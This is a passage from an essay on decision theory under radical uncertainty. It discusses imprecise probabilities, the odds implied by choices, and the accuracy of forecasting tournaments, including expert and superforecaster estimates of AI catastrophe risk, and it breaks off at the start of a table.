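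These two remedies can give opposite answers. Suppose that attacking a country would do 60 units of harm whatever the country is doing, and that leaving it alone would do 100 units if it is building weapons and none if it isn't. If the chance that it is building them is between 20% and 90%, the expected harm of leaving it alone is between 20 and 90 units. If the government sticks to its default, it keeps the peace. On the worst-case rule it attacks, just as it would if it had arbitrarily put the chance at 90%. A government that declines to pick a single probability must therefore still explain why its range goes as high as 90%, or why peace should be the default.

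Gilboa and colleagues are more persuasive about what Savage's theory requires of people. In the problem with a single urn, the states are the three colours, and the person sees which colour came up. With two urns, a state has to specify what a draw from *each* urn would produce, although the person draws from only one. Four such states give 2⁴ = 16 conceivable bets, but only four are on offer. Someone choosing between two businesses is in the same position, because he will never find out how the one he rejected would have done. A person may reasonably want consistent preferences among the bets he could make, without feeling obliged to rank imaginary ones.

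### Shackle's potential surprise

All these theories still begin with a list of states. Shackle, a British economist who worked out his theory in *Expectation in Economics* (1949), thought that people making important decisions seldom have such a list. They have to imagine the possibilities themselves, and they know they will miss some.

Shackle also thought frequencies were no help with decisions that can be made only once. Napoleon could not fight Waterloo a hundred times and count how often the Prussians arrived too late. A manufacturer who goes bankrupt cannot average the loss with later successes. Shackle called such decisions crucial, because making one permanently changes the circumstances in which the person made it.

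Shackle proposed replacing probability with potential surprise, which is how surprised a person expects to be if something happens. It runs from zero, for what seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for what seems impossible. Suppose someone about to open a copper mine uses a scale from 0 to 10. He gives 0 to the price of copper rising, staying level or falling slightly, because none of these would surprise him at all. He gives 4 to a war that closes the mine and 6 to a cheap substitute for copper.

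He then thinks of a new possibility, a tax on exports, and gives it a 3. He doesn't have to change his other figures. If he had divided 100% among the possibilities he knew about, he would have had to reduce their shares to make room for the tax. He could have set aside a share for "anything else", but he would have had no way to judge its size. The surprise of "war or a substitute" is 4, the smaller of the two figures, because the pair is no more surprising than its less surprising member.

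Shackle argued that such a person decides by comparing one gain with one loss, rather than by averaging the possibilities. These are the gain and the loss that strike him most when he considers both their size and how surprising they would be.

This is a plausible description of how people feel before a big decision, but it can lead them to choose badly. Suppose two ventures have the same possible gain and loss. One would fail in five perfectly plausible ways and succeed in one, and the other would succeed in five and fail in one. Neither success nor failure would be surprising in either venture, so on Shackle's theory a person has no reason to prefer the second. Most people would prefer it because they think it is more likely to succeed. Shackle avoided having to divide 100% among the possible outcomes, but this left his theory with no way to express that one venture is more likely to succeed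 than the other.

His measure of surprise has nevertheless long been used outside economics. The philosopher Isaac Levi adapted it to describe how firmly people hold their beliefs, and computer scientists use the same mathematics under the name of possibility theory. More recently, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø tried to make probability accommodate new possibilities. In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), they proposed that someone who discovers a new outcome should shrink his old probabilities in proportion. If he thought a war was twice as likely as a substitute, he should still think so after he thinks of the tax. The rule doesn't determine how much probability he should give the new outcome.

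### Davidson on statistics and the future

Davidson, an American follower of Keynes, based the objection on how the world works rather than on people's imagination. In *Rational Expectations* (1982), he attacked the assumption that people can learn what to expect from past statistics. He argued that they can do this only if the economy is ergodic, which roughly means that averages over a long stretch of the past match averages over the future. The planets closely fit this description, but Davidson thought that economies often don't, partly because of Shackle's crucial decisions, such as building a railway or starting a new industry, which change the conditions that produced the old statistics.

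Like Keynes, Davidson used uncertainty to explain why people hold money. He also used it to explain why they sign contracts that fix payments in advance, and he added a reason why more data would not remove the uncertainty.

The reason is weaker than it looks, because a process can fail to be ergodic and still have exact probabilities. Suppose that a share price starts at £1,000 and goes up or down by £1 each day on the toss of a fair coin. It has no normal level to return to, so its average over the last ten years is not an estimate of its average over the next ten. But anyone who knows about the coin can calculate that after 10,000 days the standard deviation is

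√10,000 × £1 = £100,

and that the chance of a price above £1,100 is about 16%. Davidson therefore needed a stronger claim, that the economy follows no stable rule which people could discover, even about how its prices change. This may be true of inventions and wars. It's much less plausible for car accidents, or for how many people will buy bread next week.

### Kay and King's *Radical Uncertainty*

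Kay wrote *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) with Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. They accepted that people can imagine some of the events that later surprise them. In the book, which came out as Covid-19 was spreading, they had warned that the world must expect an epidemic of a disease caused by a virus that did not yet exist. But Kay argues that it makes no sense to ask how probable it was that such an epidemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

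Kay and King recommend starting with the question "What is going on here?" The answer should lead to what they call a reference narrative, a realistic story of how a plan is meant to unfold. For a couple saving for retirement, it might be that both keep their jobs until 65 and have paid off the house by then. Kay and King define a risk as anything that could derail that story. Since nobody can calculate the best plan, they advise looking for one that is good enough and will survive events nobody predicted.

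Kay takes two methods for this from engineering. Modularity means one part of a system can fail without bringing down the rest, and redundancy means having more capacity than seems necessary. He writes that people saw both as inefficient before the financial crisis. Regulators let banks combine activities that had been separate, and banks paid out "surplus" capital to their shareholders. When their loans went bad, the banks had too little capital left.

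This is good advice, but it leaves open how much redundancy to have. A bank that held enough capital to survive the failure of every loan could hardly lend at all, and a hospital can't keep a spare of everything. Deciding which dangers to prepare for means weighing how likely they are as well as how much harm they would do. Kay and King did this when they told readers to expect an epidemic. Gilboa and colleagues make a similar point about economic theories that leave people without a preference. They argue that such theories are incomplete because "decisions will eventually be made".

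Weighing dangers does not require exact probabilities. A hospital manager might be sure that an epidemic in the next twenty years is more likely than an earthquake, and that its chance is well above 5%, without being able to choose between 30% and 60%. That could be enough to justify buying the ventilators. Kay and King's case is strongest against people who would insist on one of those figures, but it weakens when they write as if the dangers could not be compared at all.

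Some of Kay's arguments are too broad. He considers it meaningless to say there is a 0.7 probability that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it either is or it isn't. But a die that someone has thrown and covered with a cup either shows a six or doesn't, and most people would still say the probability of a six is one in six. He also warns that a stranger who offers a bet probably knows something we don't. That is a good reason to refuse the bet, but it doesn't apply to a farmer deciding what to plant, who isn't betting against someone better informed.

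In a short 2018 article for Prospect magazine, Kay suggested that Ramsey and Savage had won mainly because a world of probabilities was easier to describe with axioms and mathematics. That may explain what happened in the 1950s. But three decades before Kay's article, Schmeidler, Gilboa and Bewley had shown that economists can build theories from axioms without assigning each event a single probability.

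### Recent work on both approaches

Recent formal work has moved closer to the idea that people can't list every possibility. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2025), Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues describe a decision-maker who has several models and suspects that all of them are wrong. She also considers probabilities that none of her models contains, but gives them less weight the further they are from the nearest model. Central bankers might do this with three theories of inflation, none of which they fully believe. The decision-maker still has to know what each action would produce in every state, so she can't account for an invention that nobody has thought of.

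The inconsistent choices that Dembo and colleagues found in their 2026 experiment are a problem for economists who use the formal theories to predict behaviour, but they matter less to a central bank that wants a cautious rule.

Writers on radical uncertainty have concentrated on business decisions. In *Uncertainty and Enterprise* (2025), Amar Bhidé returns to Knight to ask how entrepreneurs persuade others to back ventures that have no track record. An entrepreneur who has no statistics on similar cases can still give an investor evidence and a story that connects that evidence to the product. The investor can question the story and ask for more evidence before deciding whether to invest.

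## What a choice reveals about the odds behind it

People who decline to state a probability still have to act, and Keynes granted that they then behave as if they had calculated one. His opponents can reply that such people do have a probability, and that an observer can infer it from their choices. How much the observer can infer depends on how many choices he sees and what he knows about their aims.

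### Bounds from two decisions

Suppose a river may flood a city in the next few decades, and a flood would do £1,000 million of damage. An engineer offers to build a wall that would certainly prevent it, for £10 million. The city council turns her down, saying that nobody can know the probability of a flood. A year later she finds that raising an old embankment would give the same protection for £2 million, and the council agrees.

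If *p* is the probability of a flood, the expected loss without protection is *p* × £1,000 million. A council that weighs expected losses would refuse the wall only if

*p* × 1,000 < 10, so *p* < 1%,

and would raise the embankment only if

*p* × 1,000 > 2, so *p* > 0.2%.

The council has never mentioned a probability, but it acts as if the probability lay between 0.2% and 1%. Inferring this range requires both decisions, because the refusal alone would fit a probability of zero and the acceptance alone would fit certainty.

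The range assumes that the council considered each scheme separately. If the engineer had offered both at once, the council would have turned down the wall at any probability, because the embankment does the same job for less. The range also assumes that the council's estimate stayed the same during the year. A wet winter might have raised it from 0.1% to 5%, and then no single probability would explain both decisions.

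More decisions narrow the range. If the council would also have paid £5 million for protection but not £7 million, the probability lies between 0.5% and 0.7%. To find a single figure, an observer would need to know the council's answer at every price in between, which assumes it has one. Savage guaranteed a single figure by assuming completeness and an unlimited supply of coin tosses. A real council makes only a few decisions about floods in a decade, so its conduct will usually fit many probabilities, though it may fit none. A council that refuses protection at £4 million and accepts it at £6 million, on the same evidence, acts as if *p* were both below 0.4% and above 0.6%.

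The range also depends on how bad the council thinks a flood would be:

| Loss from a flood, in the council's view | Probabilities that fit both decisions |
|---|---|
| £200 million | 1% to 5% |
| £1,000 million | 0.2% to 1% |
| £5,000 million | 0.04% to 0.2% |

The two decisions show only that the probability multiplied by the loss is between £2 million and £10 million. Ramsey had the same difficulty with his traveller at the crossroads, whose belief he could not calculate without knowing how much the man disliked walking. If the council thought the wall would hold in only half of all floods, its refusal would fit any probability up to 2%. If it had only £4 million to spend, we could infer nothing about floods from its refusal.

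### Buying at one price and selling at another

The council's best reply is that it can lack a single figure without being inconsistent. Cedric Smith made this reply precise in 1961, and the statistician Peter Walley developed it into a general theory in a 1991 book.

A ticket pays £100 if the government loses the next election. A woman would buy it for £30 or less and sell it for £70 or more, but at prices in between she does nothing. A bookmaker cannot make a Dutch book against her, which is a set of trades that loses her money whatever happens. If the government had a 50% chance of losing, the ticket would be worth £50, so every trade she accepts would have a positive expected value. A Dutch book would have a negative expected value at every probability, including 50%, so she never accepts one. She does not have to believe in the 50%, because the proof needs only one probability that makes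 all her trades favourable.

*De Finetti on Uncertainty* quotes an example that Smith gave in 1965. He was willing to bet £2 to win £1 that a day would be sunny, or £1 to win £4 that it would be wet. He therefore thought sun between two and four times as probable as rain, and he added, "I do not need to be more precise than this".

In Walley's theory, a person's highest buying price for a bet can differ from his lowest selling price, and he has a single fair price only when the two are equal. Someone with two prices can still be inconsistent. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, a guide to the theory, Miranda describes a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays €10,000 if the ball is green, €5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. Another prize, on the same draw, pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. If the contestant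 pays €5,000 for the first prize and €5,500 for the second, he has spent €10,500 and can win at most €10,000.

Prices for separate events can also leave out part of what a person thinks. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives the example of someone who judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. These judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. But the three ranges also allow a win to have a probability of 1/3 and a draw 1/2, which he has ruled out. An observer who knew only his prices for each result would not know that he would willingly swap a bet on a draw for the same bet on a win.

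De Finetti and Savage replied to Smith in their joint paper of 1962 that when a person makes a decision, she implicitly resolves her earlier indecision. This is hard to apply to the woman with the election ticket. Suppose one person offers to sell her a ticket for £45, another offers to buy one for £55, and she refuses both. If she had a single probability and no other reason to refuse, the first refusal would mean that her probability was below 45% and the second that it was above 55%. Both cannot be true, so her decisions have not resolved her indecision into a single number.

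She may have had other reasons, such as suspecting that the people making the offers knew more than she did. De Finetti and Savage accepted that people have a "non-betting zone". They compared this reluctance to an insurance firm's staying out of unfamiliar fields, and said they themselves did not aim to bet on every occasion. But they regarded it as a fact about behaviour that had no bearing on what consistency requires.

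The woman's caution can still cost her money, much as the man's did when he sold his two tickets on the unknown urn separately. If she considers bets one at a time, she may refuse two that together would have guaranteed her a profit.

*De Finetti on Uncertainty* reports that de Finetti and Savage did find a use for Smith's ranges when an observer has incomplete knowledge of the opinions behind a decision. One of their cases was a group that has to decide collectively, as the city council does. Suppose that five of its nine members think the chance of a flood is 0.5% and four think it is 3%. They vote five to four against the wall and unanimously for the embankment. The range of 0.2% to 1% includes the majority's estimate but not that of the other four members, so "the council's probability" at best describes how the vote came out.

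### Staying with a default that people dispute

A bettor who dislikes both prices can decline to bet, but the council has to either build the wall or leave the city without one. Using Smith and Walley's prices, the council can avoid exploitation without settling on a single probability, but those prices don't determine what it should do about a scheme whose cost falls inside its range.

Bewley answered that a person who cannot compare two options keeps to his existing plan. Suppose the council thinks the chance of a flood is somewhere between 0.3% and 3%, so that protection is worth between £3 million and £30 million. The embankment costs £2 million and is worth building at every probability in the range. The wall costs £10 million and is worth building at only some of those probabilities, so the council keeps to its plan of doing nothing.

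These decisions seemed to show a probability between 0.2% and 1%, but this council takes 3% seriously. Its refusal to build the wall shows only that the *lowest* probability in its range is below 1%. Now suppose the wall already exists, the council has always maintained it, and it needs £10 million of repairs. A council with the same opinions would pay for the repairs, and an observer who assumed it was weighing expected losses would conclude that it put the chance of a flood above 1%. When the probability needed to justify the cost falls inside the council's range, the decision reveals the council's default and very little about its odds.

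This causes trouble when people disagree about the default. The finance officer says the council spends nothing until someone has made a case for it. The engineer says the city has always had protection, and anyone who wants to remove it must make the case. Bewley's theory doesn't settle which default is right, yet the default determines whether the council pays for the repairs.

The council could instead compare the mistakes it might make. If the chance of a flood is 3%, letting the wall decay costs £30 million in expected damage and saves £10 million in repairs, a net loss of £20 million. If the chance is 0.3%, repairing the wall costs £10 million and saves £3 million in expected damage, a net loss of £7 million. A council that wants to keep its largest possible mistake small should therefore repair the wall. Economists call this rule minimax regret, and the council can apply it without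 settling on a single probability of a flood. But in this case, following the rule means repairing the wall whenever the midpoint of the range is above 1%. The midpoint here is 1.65%, so the council makes the same choice as it would if it had put the probability of a flood at 1.65%.

A default is easier to defend when people agreed on it before they knew whom it would favour. Criminal courts acquit when the evidence is inadequate, under a rule that lawmakers debated openly and had reasons for, because they thought one kind of mistake worse than the other. The council can have a similar debate about its wall, in which it will argue about how bad each mistake would be and probably about how likely each one is.

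### When an event changes what a prize is worth

So far the observer has known what the money was worth to the person choosing. Robert Aumann raised the case in which the event itself changes what the money is worth, in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) works through several versions of his example, in which a man's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose the man is a surgeon. His wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, and a decision theorist offers to find out by having him bet.

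The husband thinks that she has an even chance. If she dies, however, he will enjoy everything half as much, so £100 will be worth only £50 to him. A bet that pays £100 if she lives is worth

1/2 × 100 = 50,

and a bet that pays £100 if she dies is worth

1/2 × 50 = 25.

He values the first bet twice as highly as the second, so the decision theorist concludes that he gives her a two in three chance of surviving. The husband's choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so nothing in them would warn the theorist of the mistake. In general,

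odds implied by his bets = odds he believes × relative value of money,

where the odds are those of death against survival, and the relative value is what a pound is worth to him if she dies divided by what it is worth if she lives. Someone who does not know the relative value can make almost any belief fit the bets.

The mistake is greatest when the prize would be worthless to the winner. Suppose a mountaineer with no family can buy a ticket that pays £1,000 if he dies on tomorrow's climb. He would pay nothing for it whether he thought the danger was one in a million or one in five, so by Savage's method his probability of dying is zero in both cases. A climber with children might pay something, but his price would depend on both how dangerous he thought the climb was and how much he wanted them to have the money.

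Sometimes the problem does show in the choices. In another of Baccelli's versions, the wife's death would make the husband more cautious, so that any sum would be worth only its square root to him. He can bet on her death, which he thinks has a probability of 50%, or on an event with a probability of 10% that can happen only if she lives. With a prize of £100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other bet 0.1 × 100 = 10. With a prize of £9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9. He therefore prefers the other bet when the prize is £100 and the bet on her death when it is £9, which violates Savage's fourth postulate.

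Savage answered Aumann much as he had dealt with the bathing suit and the tennis racket, by redescribing the consequences. The husband gets either "£100 and she has died" or "£100 and she has lived", and each of these has a fixed value. This removes the contradiction, but Baccelli objects that Savage's theory needs preferences between all conceivable acts, which would now include one that gives the husband "£100 and she has lived" even if the operation kills her. No one could offer him that, and it is unclear what he would be imagining if he said he preferred it.

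In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accepted that more than one set of probabilities fits the same choices when the value of an outcome depends on events, and they proposed an economic reason for selecting one. Baccelli prefers another of their methods, in which the theorist asks the husband to compare imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, such as one with a 40% chance of "£100 and she has lived" and a 60% chance of "£50 and she has died". Because the theorist supplies the probabilities, the husband's answers depend only on how much he values each outcome. If they show that money would be worth half as much to him after her death, the theorist can correct the two-to-one odds and recover the even chance.

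But nobody can offer the husband a lottery that decides whether his wife lives, so the theorist has to rely on what he says he would prefer. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. This is a serious concession for a theory whose attraction was that it measured belief by what people do. It also raises the question of why the theorist doesn't just ask the husband how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed.

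Some decision theorists are content to know only the product of probability and value, because it is enough to predict much of what people do. An insurer forecasting how many people will buy a policy may need nothing more. The product does little to help the surgeon's wife, who wants his opinion to make her own decision.

### Three claims about implicit odds

Implicit odds are the probabilities at which a choice would be the best one, given stated costs and benefits. The weakest claim about them is that the council's decision fits some odds. This shows very little, because almost any single decision does, unless the council pays more than £1,000 million to prevent £1,000 million of damage. But a series of decisions can fit no odds at all, as the choices of many of Ellsberg's respondents did, and this shows that no set of probabilities lies behind them.

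A stronger claim is that the council's decisions, given the stakes, put limits on the odds behind them. This holds only if the observer is right about the damage a flood would do, how well the wall would work and what the council could afford, and if the council was weighing expected losses. The claim is useful because it gives the two sides something definite to discuss. The engineer can point out that refusing the wall was the best decision only if the chance of a flood was below 1%. The council can reply that she has overestimated the damage, or that it follows a different rule and has a reason for its default. But if it accepts all her assumptions, it can't also claim that its decision had nothing to do with how likely a flood is.

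Saying that the council *believes* the chance is below 1% is a claim about why it refused. A council would also have built no wall if it had lost the engineer's letter, or if it thought the chance might be as high as 3% but kept to its existing plan. To learn what the members believe, an observer needs other evidence, such as what they say in private or whether they have bought houses near the river. A member who voted against the wall may be telling the truth when she denies believing that the chance is below 1%, but she still has to explain why she voted as if she did.

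## How accurate numerical estimates of one-off events have been

A council that puts the chance of a flood below 1% may be badly mistaken, and a decade without a flood would not show whether it was. Knight thought that the estimates behind unique decisions were largely impossible to study, although he expected people to judge each other by how often they had been right. Psychologists have since done this systematically by asking many people for the probabilities of many unrelated events, waiting to see what happens, and scoring the answers.

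The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating one's confidence worsens the expected score. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 90% can expect 0.25.

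### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the first large study of this kind in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who were overconfident and struggled to do better than simple statistical models. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts had little incentive to do their best, since they were anonymous and nobody won or lost in public.

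In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for the American intelligence services, started a contest in which five research teams forecast such things as the price of oil, changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe, and clashes between China and Japan. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. This question resembles Keynes's about a European war, but it has a threshold and a closing date.

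The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Its best method for combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure is hard to interpret, because many questions become easy shortly before they close. Comparisons with other forecasters are more informative. The method beat the average of a control group, whose members worked alone without training, by 60%, and it beat the rival teams by 40%.

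Much of the project's advantage came from averaging people's forecasts and then moving the average closer to 0% or 100%. Suppose two people each start by giving an event a 50% chance, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence should say about 84%. Training people to avoid common errors, recruiting better forecasters and letting them work together each added roughly 10%.

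Each year the project also put the best 2% of its forecasters into special teams and called them superforecasters. Their scores did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they would have if the forecasters had only been lucky. The title and the able teammates may have helped, but Tetlock and colleagues say they don't know how much.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) present this research as an answer to people who, like Keynes in 1937, doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to unique events. It does answer the claim that one person's number is useless to anyone else, at least for events a few months away. Keynes could still say that the evidence did not determine the number. A good average score shows that a forecaster's figures were informative as a group, but not that 35% was the right figure for a particular clash at sea, when 30% or 40% might have been equally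 reasonable.

### What vague words cost

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean that the odds were favourable. Many analysts nevertheless prefer words to numbers, because they think numbers imply more precision than anyone has.

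Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether precise probabilities carry information that rounded ones lose. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 members of the Good Judgment Project on 380 yes-or-no questions, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider category, and scored it again. With three categories, corresponding to low, moderate and high confidence, a forecast of 95% becomes 83.3%. If rounding removes only false precision, the scores should not get worse.

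| | Average Brier score before rounding | Loss with seven equal categories | Loss with three | Loss with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' median losses were 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%. These percentages look more dramatic than they are, because the superforecasters' scores were often close to zero. A forecast of 1% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding it to 7% raises the score about fiftyfold, but 7% is still an excellent forecast.

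For most people, seven categories were nearly as accurate as exact figures. Using the seven phrases that American intelligence analysts have officially used since 2015, which cover unequal ranges, reduced the whole group's accuracy by only 0.7% on average. The typical superforecaster could make use of about 11 categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide. That is much more precise than "fair chance" but much less precise than the decimal places that Savage's postulates imply, and it fits de Finetti's claim to an adequate approximation well.

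Friedman and colleagues did not ask anyone to forecast in words, so their experiment measures how much accuracy numerical forecasts lose when rounded, not how well people would forecast if they had never thought in numbers. The forecasters were also volunteers. But the ability to make fine distinctions does not seem to be limited to mathematicians. An hour of training and working in a team both helped people make finer distinctions, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy.

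### Forecasts further ahead

Even a perfect forecaster does worse when the event is further away. Suppose a share price stands at £1,010 and goes up or down by £1 a day on the toss of a coin. The chance that it will be at least £1,000 is about 86% after 100 days and about 54% after 10,000 days. Someone who knew all about the coin would give these probabilities, and her expected Brier score would worsen from about 0.12 to about 0.25, the same as for a person who always says 50%.

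On average, people in the Good Judgment Project made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues set aside the easiest last-minute forecasts and divided the rest into three equal groups by how far ahead they were made. Rounding generally made the forecasts in all three groups less accurate. These data can't show how well people predict events several years away, as Keynes's investor in a copper mine would need to, let alone events in 2100.

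### Forecasts about AI

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments were badly suited to threats to humanity's survival, because forecasters learn so slowly whether they were right. Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger and Tetlock work with, tried to adapt tournaments to such threats. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

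The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that estimates also varied within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more.

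The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. When researchers tried this method on the effects of Covid policies, it worked about as well as ordinary scoring. It encourages people to think hard if they believe that others will do the same and get closer to the truth, but it also rewards them for making a mistake that everyone shares.

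Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's views much. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when nothing will soon prove them wrong. But someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would forecast the same way. That belief does not explain as easily why the worried group also overestimated how worried other people were.

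By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
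| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the results were not independent, and it is fairer to say the superforecasters made one large mistake than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would make the chance of all four about one in 32,000.

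Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram; the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all the questions in their fields, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters.

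Individual members of both groups did no better than a rule that nothing would change or a rule that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views about extinction to trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and those views. With 38 questions, many of them not about AI, it could easily have missed a weak connection. So far, these scores don't help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

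Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
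|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are not an update of the 3% from 2022, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is much less than extinction, and each figure assumes a particular speed of progress. They do show how being wrong about AI's abilities could affect an estimate of its dangers. Suppose someone accepts the figures for 2100 and considers only these two worlds. If she raises her probability of rapid progress from 25% to 75%, her probability of catastrophe rises from

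(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 2%) = 4%

to 8%.

The same survey asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. People will be able to score these answers if they can agree on what counts. The survey also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this as restricting a first release, because the company had already released both models.

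### Whether a record can expose exaggerated rare risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record could not show that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

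They use the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5%. Forecaster F says 0.5% and forecaster G says 1%. If the event does not happen, F scores ln(0.995/0.99), or about 0.005, higher than G. If it happens, F scores ln(0.01/0.005), or about 0.69, lower. On average F scores about 0.0015 higher.

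Now let the true probability be *p*, anywhere from 0 to ε, where ε is G's minimum of 0.01, and write *x* for *p*/ε. Averaged over these rare events, F's gain per event is approximately

ε ∫₀¹ (1 − *x* + *x* ln *x*) d*x* = ε(1 − 1/2 − 1/4) = ε/4 = 0.0025.

The variance of that gain is approximately

ε ∫₀¹ *x*(ln *x*)² d*x* = ε/4 = 0.0025.

Only one event in a hundred is this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast different events, so luck with the other 99 affects the comparison. But forecasters in tournaments usually answer the same questions. If F and G forecast the same events, their forecasts for the other 99 are identical and score the same. The average gain and the variance per event are then each a hundredth of what they were, or 0.000025.

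After *N* independent events, F can expect to be ahead by 0.000025*N*, with a standard deviation of √(0.000025*N*). For a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations:

0.000025*N* = 1.645 × √(0.000025*N*), so *N* = 1.645² / 0.000025 ≈ 108,000.

If every event has a true probability below 1%, the figure of 0.0025 applies instead, and

*N* = 1.645² / 0.0025 ≈ 1,080.

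These answers are slightly too low, because only about five of the rare events would happen in either case, and the normal curve only roughly approximates such small counts. F's real chance of being ahead is nearer 93%. For the Brier score, the same method gives about 80,000 shared events, or 800 if all of them are rare, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor give a figure of about a trillion.

Their estimate is reasonable for different events, though it is too low, since keeping the exact constants raises it to about two billion. But it does not follow, as they conclude, that nobody could ever detect this kind of exaggeration. A researcher could ask people about a thousand possible coups, epidemics and bankruptcies, each with a true chance below 1%, and count how many happened. G would say 1% every time and so expect ten to happen, but about five would.

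Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose someone assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose real chances are one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the estimates were right, the chance of none happening would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The tournaments so far have not run such a test. The Good Judgment Project collected almost 900,000 forecasts on 380 questions, but for this purpose those forecasts cover 380 events at most. According to AI Impacts, IARPA also chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%.

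The outcome will reveal little about the accuracy of forecasts that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. If AI has not caused it by then, that will barely distinguish a forecast of 3% from one of 0.38%, because people who gave either figure expected humanity to survive. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would then favour the lower one by only about 51 to 49.

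Testing a forecaster on a thousand other rare events could still reveal that he exaggerates unlikely dangers of every kind, which would be a reason to distrust his estimates of extinction risk. But a forecaster who did well on coups and epidemics could still be wrong about AI, because, as Knight held, a record shows skill only within a limited field.

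## Refusals to put a number on AI catastrophe

People who decline to give a probability of AI catastrophe may be refusing quite different things. One person may have a figure in mind but think that no government should act on it. Another may think that the evidence supports only a wide range, or that nobody can list the catastrophes the figure is supposed to cover. Each refusal resembles a position from the older dispute:

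| What the person refuses to do | Position it most resembles |
|---|---|
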